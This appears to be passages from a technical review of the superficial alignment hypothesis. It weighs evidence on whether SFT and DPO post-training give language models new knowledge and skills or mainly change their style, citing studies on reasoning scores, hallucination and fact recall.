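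In its strong form, the hypothesis implies that a few examples should be enough and that more should add little beyond polish. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that a handful of examples changed a model's style, but that its scores on mathematics and multi-step reasoning kept rising as they added more. The SFT experiments in *Olmo 3* also suggest that more examples can improve more than style, since adding science examples raised MMLU scores by 3.4 points.

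Post-training can also teach a model new content, but the model may apply it to the wrong questions. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT on one question's answer made that answer more probable as a reply to unrelated questions. They suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model uses a fact or phrase learned for one question in its answer to another.

Zhao and colleagues hold a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which post-training mostly reinforces existing abilities but can still make a model much better at using them. This version fits the recall experiments by Yang and colleagues, where rewarding correct facts helped most on questions the model could already answer in some attempts.

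DPO can in principle teach a model a new fact. If the chosen and rejected answers differ only in which vitamin they give for scurvy, the bracketed term in the gradient reflects only that difference. But most chat pairs differ in more than a single fact, and the weight on a pair shrinks once the model can tell the two answers apart, which it may do from tone or length alone. Even when Yang and colleagues used pairs that differed by a single fact, recall barely improved, though their DPO training may have been too light to show the full effect of such pairs.
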